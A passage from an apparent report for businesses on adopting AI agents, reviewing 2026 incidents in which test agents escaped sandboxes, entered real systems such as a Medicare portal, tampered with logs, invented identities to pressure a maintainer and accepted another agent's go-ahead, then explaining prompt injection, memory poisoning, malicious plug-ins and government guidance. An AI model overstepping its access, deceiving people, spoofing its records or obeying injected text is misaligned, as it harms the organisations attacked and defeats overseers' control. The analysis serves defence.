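Officials were more troubled by the delay. The intrusion took place on 18 June, and OpenAI found it on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), during a review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. Of the 84 days between the intrusion and the notice, 54 passed before OpenAI knew and another 30 before it told anyone in Canberra. (Counted on a single clock, the total is 83 days, because 18 June is the American date and 10 September the Australian one.)

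The notice was then slow to reach senior officials. OpenAI had emailed it to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to collect public tips about security flaws. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, Australian time, and said investigators would also look at why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

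OpenAI has since reported at least one intrusion much faster. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that OpenAI now monitors models live during tests and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this let the company notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. The premier had said that an OpenAI agent accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

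According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), Australia's rapid review of the Medicare case led to 18 recommendations, including one on mandatory incident reporting, but the government did not release the review's findings. What the public knows about the agent's actions therefore still comes largely from OpenAI's own account and the tabled emails.

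### Exercises that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It found six in which Claude had entered real systems. These six runs affected three organisations, with four affecting the same one.

*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) describes three incidents involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions described the environment as simulated and without an internet connection. Anthropic said the models were able to reach live systems because outside contractors' test environments were misconfigured.

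The earliest intrusion dated from April, so it went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion themselves, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

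The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned companies using agents that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More disclosures followed. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. It counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

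AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. From 25 to 28 July, it ran cyber challenges 122 times across seven models, with the filters against hacking disabled. AISI catalogued 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations without permission, across 10 of those runs. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the most serious as an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the agents also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and attributes most of the actions to Claude Mythos 5.

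These attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. This was far faster than in the other cases, probably because somebody was watching outgoing traffic during the test.

Agents went out of bounds in about 8% of AISI's runs and about 0.004% of those Anthropic reviewed. Claude Mythos 5 appears in both sets, so the gap doesn't mean that AISI tested worse models. AISI gave its agents a live connection and hard challenges, while Anthropic counted every run in which a connection was possible. Because the set-up can change the rate this much, neither figure is a sensible estimate of how often agents would go out of bounds in an office.

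### Failures in customers' hands

The gym-booking assistant described earlier was in ordinary use when it took another customer off a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) classes its behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. ASD published its notice on 11 August, a day after ABC News reported the case. The notice doesn't identify the model or give the date of the booking, so the case is a useful illustration but is poorly documented.

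Other evidence about everyday behaviour is less direct. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores cases by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case, which is fairly reassuring where such monitoring is in place.

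In the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR's investigators examined were spoofed. A company that relies on an agent's own transcript should keep a separate record, such as the database's log of changes.

There is also some evidence that intrusions are rare. According to Infobae, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found nothing like the Medicare case on Australian sites. But the search covered only one kind of intrusion in one country, and it was presumably not designed to find an assistant that archived complaints or confused two customers.

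The small number of published customer cases is weak evidence that few have occurred. Developers can search records of millions of runs, and after July they had a strong reason to do so. A company whose assistant deletes the wrong record may not notice, and has little reason to tell anyone if it does. The operator of the Medicare portal missed an intrusion by an agent it had never dealt with. A company may find it harder still to spot misuse by its own assistant, because the assistant logs in with valid credentials and routinely changes records.

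| Case | Type of use | Access | Action and known harm | Time to discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face, July | Test, reduced safeguards | Internet meant to be off; package service available | Ran code on dozens of servers; took limited private data and credentials | 8 days for OpenAI | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents, DseWiki | Test | Could edit a public wiki | Took over the wiki for about six weeks | Months, by outsiders | Early September |
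| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, June | Internal test, usual safeguards absent | Internet, for research | Read non-public files and wrote a test file; no known access to patient records | 54 days | Government after 84 days; public on 24 September |
| Claude models, three organisations, from April | Test | Internet supposedly off, in fact on | Entered live systems | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Victims on 27 July; public on 30 July |
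| Google's Gemini, three companies, May | Test | – | Entered real systems | – | Public by late September |
| AISI's agents, July | Test, safeguards disabled | Internet on by design | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; no known harm | 3 days at most | Public by 5 August |
| Gym-booking assistant | Customer use | Could change bookings | Broke booking rules; another customer lost a place on a waiting list | – | Press report on 10 August |

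### How the agents got past their limits

In most of these cases, the agent was pursuing its assigned goal by a route nobody intended. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort on reasoning. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on tasks that were too hard or impossible, and on minor operational mistakes.

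An office can create the same conditions by accident. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to resolve every complaint by Friday, but two require a file the assistant has no permission to open. A good employee would report the problem, but an agent that treats the instruction as absolute might look for another way into the file or close the complaints without resolving them. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is impossible, which suggests that it could not rely on them to do so before.

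People also trusted boundaries that failed or were never enforced. Claude's instructions stated that there was no internet connection, but the test environment provided one. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was sealed, but the agents combined several unknown flaws to get out. The Medicare portal refused the agent's request, which would have stopped an ordinary visitor, but a flaw in the old system left a way round the refusal. A company also relies on an unenforced boundary when it writes "do not contact customers without approval" in an assistant's instructions and leaves the send button enabled.

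Even an agent that hesitates may accept permission from the wrong source. One agent in the Hugging Face attack held back from running code there because its task did not cover outside systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Companies increasingly run several agents together, with one drafting work and another checking it. If any of them can approve an action, one agent's bad judgement can spread to the rest.

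Many of the agents had more access than their tasks required. The Medicare agent only needed to read published statistics, but its connection also let it send commands to a server. OpenAI's test agents needed software packages, but the service that supplied the packages could reach the whole internet. The gym's booking system apparently let one customer's assistant change another customer's place in the queue. In each case, the extra access looked harmless if people assumed the agent would do what they asked.

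### Misaligned or misconfigured?

Commentators disagree about whether the models or the people who set them up are mainly at fault in these cases. Writing for the security company CovertSwarm, Potter blames the containment in *The OpenAI agents didn’t go rogue. They went out of scope, together*. Potter argues that the agents worked hard at a task, as their developers had trained them to, and that the developers failed to keep them inside the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, gave this view some support when he told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do.

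AISI's account of its own test also suggests that the set-up played a part. The institute listed five possible contributing factors, and Pinsent Masons, another law firm, highlights the disabled safeguards, the deliberate internet access and the lack of explicit prohibitions. People can correct all of these without changing the model.

METR has asked developers to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, including what "motives" drove the agents' behaviour and how training produced those motives, The Decoder reports. Some of the best evidence that these questions matter comes from OpenAI, which reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. A faulty sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they had become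 so practised at looking for ways to do it.

Some agents also went ahead despite recognising the problem. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company, arguably without authorisation, but cited its goal of finding the solution and continued. Others on the same message board refused because they judged the attack unethical. Agents running the same model therefore differed in their willingness to attack, and a tester who watched only a handful might have seen only refusals.

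OpenAI accepts both explanations. After the attack, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that configuration matters, but OpenAI ran the test itself and measured only one kind of misbehaviour. Even a very low rate can still produce incidents when agents run millions of times.

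OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate also deserves caution, because OpenAI made it after using knowledge of the attack to improve its monitors, and because the reasoning of its newer models is harder to read.

One way to apportion the blame is to ask what a conscientious employee would have done with the same instructions and access. A professional security tester whose employer had described a target as simulated might well have attacked it, so the fault in the Anthropic cases seems to lie mostly in the configuration. A researcher looking up medical spending would not have broken into a government server after it refused a request. Missing safeguards may have made that intrusion more likely, but it still wasn't a reasonable way to do the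 job. Few employees would need a written rule against inventing people to pressure a volunteer, so unclear instructions are also a weak excuse for the agents that did this in AISI's test, unless they believed the people they were deceiving were simulated.

A company adopting a model has different work to do depending on which explanation is right. If the trouble is configuration, the security team can concentrate on permissions and network access, and the choice of model matters less. Enforced limits would also protect against later versions, at least until one is good enough to find flaws in them. If the trouble is misalignment, the choice of model matters a great deal, and the company needs to study each new version's propensities before trusting it with the same access. It also has to watch what an agent does within its permissions, since an assistant can leave unopened emails out of its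 report without crossing any technical boundary.

The Medicare case should worry such a company most, even though the damage was slight, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything and its assignment resembled work that businesses already give to agents. OpenAI's production safeguards might have stopped it, but the 100-fold improvement came from ChatGPT's own harness and instructions, which a business that builds its own harness would not have.

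## How can attackers exploit a newly adopted model?

The agents in those cases exceeded their limits without an attacker's help. Once a company connects a model to its inbox, outsiders can also try to steer the model. They mainly do this through prompt injection, which the security nonprofit OWASP ranks first among attacks on applications built on language models.

### How an email becomes an instruction

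In the earlier example, a stranger's complaint also tells the assistant to forward recent messages to an outside address. The harness combines the email and the company's standing instructions into a single block of text, which the model continues. If the model treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, it will output a request to forward the messages. The assistant is allowed to forward email, so the request passes the harness's permission check and the harness sends the messages.

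The stranger never logged in or broke any software. The assistant forwarded the messages from its own account, with the company's permissions, and the log entry looks like any other forwarded email. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the assistant and only writes something it will later read.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the company can't fix prompt injection the way it would fix SQL injection, an older flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation.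 It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and the company's instructions and the stranger's are both just tokens in that text.

Developers can train a model to give the company's instructions priority, or they can mark outside text as data. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but sees them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he doubts they can fully fix a language model. He therefore advises organisations to assume some injections will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

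A firm boundary may still be possible in the software around the model, which is where David C recommends putting protections. Microsoft's FIDES method controls which information can flow where in an agent system, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a deterministic way to prevent indirect injection. A company that buys only a better model doesn't get this kind of control.

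### How often do attacks succeed?

Much of the recent evidence comes from Gray Swan, one of the firms that tested GPT-6 Astra. It runs competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and it turns the attacks into benchmarks. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer. An attacker given 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

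Anthropic also used a Gray Swan benchmark, and reported rates of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in the other company's report, presumably because the attacks or settings differed, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable. Comparing each model with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same report is somewhat safer. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's and Opus 5's was a tenth, so Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra.

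How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapts to the model's responses succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. In the browser, attackers hijacked the agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged.

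Two months before Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic reported a large improvement in resistance to browser attacks. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in its tests across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds its own harness may not get the same protection. Opus 5 also still failed sometimes on the Gray Swan benchmark, so the browser result doesn't refute David C's argument that there is no guarantee, however low the rate gets.

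Tests that did not come from a developer cover more models, though generally older ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attempted 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model failed at least occasionally. Some general strategies worked for 21 of the 41 behaviours that attackers tried to bring about, and across several model families, so a company can't assume that an attack that works on one developer's model will fail on another's.

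*INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark, found a much higher average. An AI judge classed 19.6% of attack runs on undefended agents as compromised, and an automatic check classed 15.4% as compromised. Attacks also reduced how much useful work agents did. By the AI judge's count, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one. So an attack on an email assistant may leave more customers without a proper answer even if the assistant leaks nothing.

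| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's series | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's series | 1 / 15 | – | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 1 / 15 | – | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
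| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | – | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| 13 models | Public competition | Per attempt | – | 0.5% to 8.5% | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
| Average of the models tested | *INFUSE* | Per run | Off | 19.6% | *INFUSE* |

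Benchmarks of this kind may overstate how well the newest model resists attacks. The attacks in OpenAI's series date from competitions in the first months of 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so they were almost certainly developed against earlier models. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red in its internal tests. In those tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a large improvement against GPT-Red, but criminals may use different attacks.

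OpenAI's most relevant test for an office used dots, which are agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that work continuously and read a user's email. In each of 100 simulated runs, an agent received 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. If each attack email counts as a separate trial, the true success rate is probably below 0.02%. But the attack emails in each run went to the same agent and came from the same attacker, so it may be better to count each run as one trial. In that case, the chance of a success in a run could still be as high as 3%.

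The number of attack emails is a poor guide to how thorough the test was. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times, and reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. OpenAI's human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, although GPT-Red's attacks had all failed. OpenAI then changed the agents' instructions, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says the remaining attacks usually need a lot of preparation and are often hard to reproduce.

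### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, this chance is about 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100.

Repeated attempts to attack a model are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. The actual rate probably rises more slowly because scenarios differ in difficulty. If ten attempts on one scenario have failed, it is probably a hard one, so the eleventh is less likely to succeed than the first was. A formula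 that assumes independence therefore tends to exaggerate the risk from long runs of similar attempts, although 63% is still high.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who keeps trying at random, and automation makes this easier. OpenAI found that GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI built GPT-Red to find weaknesses before attackers do, but others can build similar tools. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are already developing tools for indirect injection against agents. It is much less clear how often criminals succeed against real companies, because nearly all published success rates come from tests.

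Attackers can also target many companies at once. Someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, with a 1% chance of success at each, can expect 100 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If all the companies use the same model and harness, the outcomes will tend to cluster, so that an attack either fails at almost all of them or works at a great many. A popular new model quickly creates this kind of shared weakness.

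David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack repeatedly, so failed requests to use a tool may be an early warning. A company that records only completed actions would miss them. For example, its logs would show that an assistant forwarded fifty messages on Thursday, but not its six failed attempts on Wednesday.

### Other ways in

An assistant needs passwords or digital keys to reach the company's email and database. A thief who gets hold of a key can use it directly, without involving the model. This is mostly an ordinary security risk, managed as for any automated account by keeping keys out of documents, replacing them regularly and limiting what each one opens. But a new model can change how the assistant treats keys it happens to find. Anthropic tested this in a deliberately weakened sandbox, mostly with tasks that a model could solve only by escaping. Claude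 Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If an outsider hijacks an assistant that tends to use keys it finds, the outsider could also exploit a key forgotten in a shared folder.

Plug-ins and tool servers connect a model to other services, such as a calendar or payment system. They also supply text that the model reads, including descriptions of what each tool does. Between July and October 2026, the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components, including servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection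 or malicious tool text, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. Ox also flagged some agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. Of these, 26% contained prompt injection or malicious tool text, 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out, and none ran code when installed or loaded.

These are shares of the components that Ox Security had already flagged, so they don't measure how likely an average plug-in is to be malicious. But they show why scanning only for malicious code is no longer enough, since a harmful skill may contain only English sentences. The other checks are familiar from conventional software but harder to carry out on plug-ins. Ox Security could identify a source owner for 93% of packages on npm, a large library of JavaScript code, but for only 70% of MCP servers. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure,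 where a customer can't verify the code or easily notice a change.

A company that changes its model should review the plug-ins it has already approved. Even if a plug-in hasn't changed since its last review, the new model may follow an instruction in the tool description that the old model ignored.

Many assistants also keep a memory of earlier work, and an attacker can try to plant a fact or instruction there. An injection in a conversation usually stops working when the conversation ends. An assistant may recall and act on a planted memory weeks later, according to David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* For example, a false note that a supplier has changed its bank details might have no effect until the next invoice arrives. A shared document that many people can edit creates much the same problem.

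Replacing the model doesn't remove such a note if the company keeps the old memory. The new model may even act on an entry that the old one never used. Ordinary data management helps here too, such as restricting who can edit documents and recording where each entry came from. Kasabji says that mainly researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning so far, so it seems less urgent than injection through email. But the demonstrations are continuing, and Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, with targets that included Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory.

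Finally, confidential data can leave the company without any attack. When a model runs on the developer's computers, everything the assistant reads goes to the developer. OpenAI, for instance, tests its models' accuracy on de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users flagged as containing errors. Business contracts may rule out such uses, and companies normally check any online supplier's terms on storage, reuse and staff access. But an agent chooses which files to open as it works, so the company can't list in advance exactly what the agent will send.

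A new model can also come with new monitoring arrangements. OpenAI introduced a system for monitoring its customers' agents with GPT-6 Astra. The system may catch a hijacked agent, but it has to process the agent's work to do so, and that work may include letters from the company's own customers. A company can avoid sending data to the developer by running an open-weight model itself, which anyone can download, such as the one described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It would then have to provide its own monitoring, and it would still be exposed to prompt injection from anyone who writes to it.

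### Does a more resistant model make the company safer?

Developers present resistance to prompt injection as a reason to upgrade, and their comparisons mostly show that newer models are more resistant. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Anthropic's Opus 5 was less than half that against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. For OpenAI's models, the attack success rate fell by about two-thirds from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

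But the improvement isn't steady. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on Anthropic's series and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 20.8%, so a company that upgraded for this reason gained almost nothing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into a chat well, but did worse when they arrived through tools and outside content, as they would with an email assistant. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In Anthropic's agent tests, which it ran without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model.

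Models in the same family can also differ in how often they follow malicious instructions. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they could find a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclose private information. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 11% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never. A company that reads about Astra's results and then buys the cheaper GPT-6 Sol may get less protection than it expects.

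Some customers of a new model will sometimes get answers from an older one. Help Net Security reports that when Claude Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a response from Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's published Gray Swan results, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 more than twice as often as against Opus 5. This probably matters little to an office that answers complaints, but a security team that gives Fable 5.2 access to source code should find out which model processes it.

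Wider permissions can cancel the gain from a more resistant model because they let each successful attack do more damage. The yearly damage is roughly the number of malicious messages, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does. If the office receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, it should expect five successes with Opus 4.8 and two with Opus 5, at their single-attempt rates.

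Now suppose the older assistant could only draft replies for an employee to check, and a successful injection wasted £200 of staff time. The yearly cost is £1,000. Reassured by the better score, the company lets the new assistant send email and change records without a check, and each successful injection now costs £20,000. The yearly cost rises to £40,000, even though attacks succeed less than half as often. These costs are invented, but the two success rates alone determine that the upgrade increases the yearly cost once the average successful attack does more than 2.5 times as much damage as before.

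New permissions can easily exceed that. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. An attacker gains very little from an assistant that can only draft replies, but could steal the whole customer database through one that can access it and send messages. OpenAI launched dots 26 days after GPT-6 Astra and gave each agent its own cloud computer and browser. The agents can also follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI's tests of dots were encouraging, but it acknowledges that such agents are more likely to encounter new emails and other outside content, so they could also encounter more malicious messages.

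None of this is a good reason to keep an old model, because attackers have had longer to study it and researchers publish some of what they find. The organisers of the public competition, for example, released 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, a family of Chinese models. A company that upgrades without changing what the assistant reads or is allowed to do should get most of the benefit that the tests suggest. The tests are weak evidence that the company can safely give the assistant more to do, because they measure how often attacks succeed, not how much the company would lose.

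## What have government cybersecurity agencies said about adopting these systems?

Government cybersecurity agencies have focused their advice on what a company lets its AI assistant do, which mostly determines how much the company could lose. The central document is the joint guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six agencies wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the British and New Zealand National Cyber Security Centres, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the American National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced the guide on 1 May, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered real systems. The agencies were therefore mostly warning about what might go wrong, and they use invented scenarios as examples.

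The agencies' basic rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer. For instance, a company that receives many address changes by email could put a form on its website and let conventional software update the records.

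Taken literally, the rule would keep the email assistant out of the customer database, because names, addresses and order histories are personal data. But the agencies also say that several agents should agree on a high-stakes action and a person should approve it, which would be unnecessary advice if agents never took such actions. They probably mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks, since they close by recommending incremental deployment, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". A company could cite the same document for or against connecting an assistant to customer records.

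### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its work requires. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's authority. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies also warn that if several agents log in with the same digital key and it never changes, anyone who steals it can pose as any of them.

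Design and configuration risks arise when an organisation sets the system up badly. The example, which is similar to the email assistant, is an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling tool without properly reviewing its privileges, and the software checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the scheduling tool, the agent keeps using permissions that the system should have rechecked for each request. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates the agents from one another. The model's own tendencies contribute almost nothing to the attack, and ordinary access controls would prevent most of it whichever model the company used.

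The behaviour category covers most of what a company can't know about a new model, including loopholes, unexpected abilities and deception. The agencies write that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it has discovered. They also suggest that when designers optimise agents for important tests, they encourage the agents to behave differently under evaluation. In the agencies' more mundane scenario, a company lets an agent that installs updates write almost anywhere on its computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Since the agent only did what somebody asked, the scenario could just as well illustrate excessive privilege.

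Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools. In the agencies' scenario, agents keep handing one another unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which sends back harmful instructions, and sensitive documents become accessible. No single bug causes the failure. The agencies add that a model may choose a tool because its description is persuasive, and that attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate one. An office with one assistant and two plug-ins is less exposed to these risks than a bank with hundreds of agents, but each new plug-in adds connections.

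Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If one agent plans a payment, another finds the invoice and a third sends the money, an investigator may struggle to work out which of them caused an overpayment. More logging only partly helps because, as the agencies point out, agents' logs are large and often repetitive, and tools may act outside the area the company monitors.

These categories are a useful checklist, but the agencies don't estimate the likelihood or cost of each, so a small company can't tell from the guide which to address first. The incidents since May suggest starting with privilege, because many of the agents involved had access they did not need.

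### What the guide asks of evaluation

The agencies want agents to be evaluated more thoroughly than language models alone, because agents work autonomously in complex environments. They say testers should start with a threat model, an analysis of what could cause harm and how, and use it to design scenarios that include unusual cases. Testers should then try to draw out everything the agent can do. One recommended technique is best-of-N sampling, which means running the same request several times and selecting the best output. If an agent gets around a locked record in one attempt out of 50, a tester who tries once will almost certainly miss it.

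The agencies also advise testers to vary the agent's autonomy, tools and models, the timing of the test and the presence of other agents. They recommend repeating capability tests throughout development and attacking the agent in a sandbox before it goes into production. Once it is in use, organisations should regularly check whether it can get past its filters, monitors and human approval steps.

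Most of this advice is meant for developers and vendors rather than companies that operate agents. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the guide as directed at organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents. But the agencies divide the advice among these groups, and they mark the part on evaluation as most relevant to developers and vendors. Operators "may want to reference" it when choosing a product. The agencies give operators shorter instructions, which are to increase access and autonomy in phases and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce the agent's scope.

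The agencies write that many testing methods are still evolving, that results may change with small differences in wording or scenario, and that tests only partly capture real conditions. They conclude that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

The agencies conclude that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This is reasonable advice even for someone who thinks serious misbehaviour is rare, because a company with a new model can't yet measure how rare it is.

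In the office, reversibility might mean that the assistant marks an order as cancelled but the warehouse waits until the next day to act on it, so an employee has time to restore it. This slows the company down somewhat. Reversibility protects records better than secrets, because nobody can recall a customer list after the assistant has emailed it to a stranger. For confidential data, the company has to rely on containment, for example by letting the assistant open only the record of the customer it is answering.

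### Britain's advice becomes more specific

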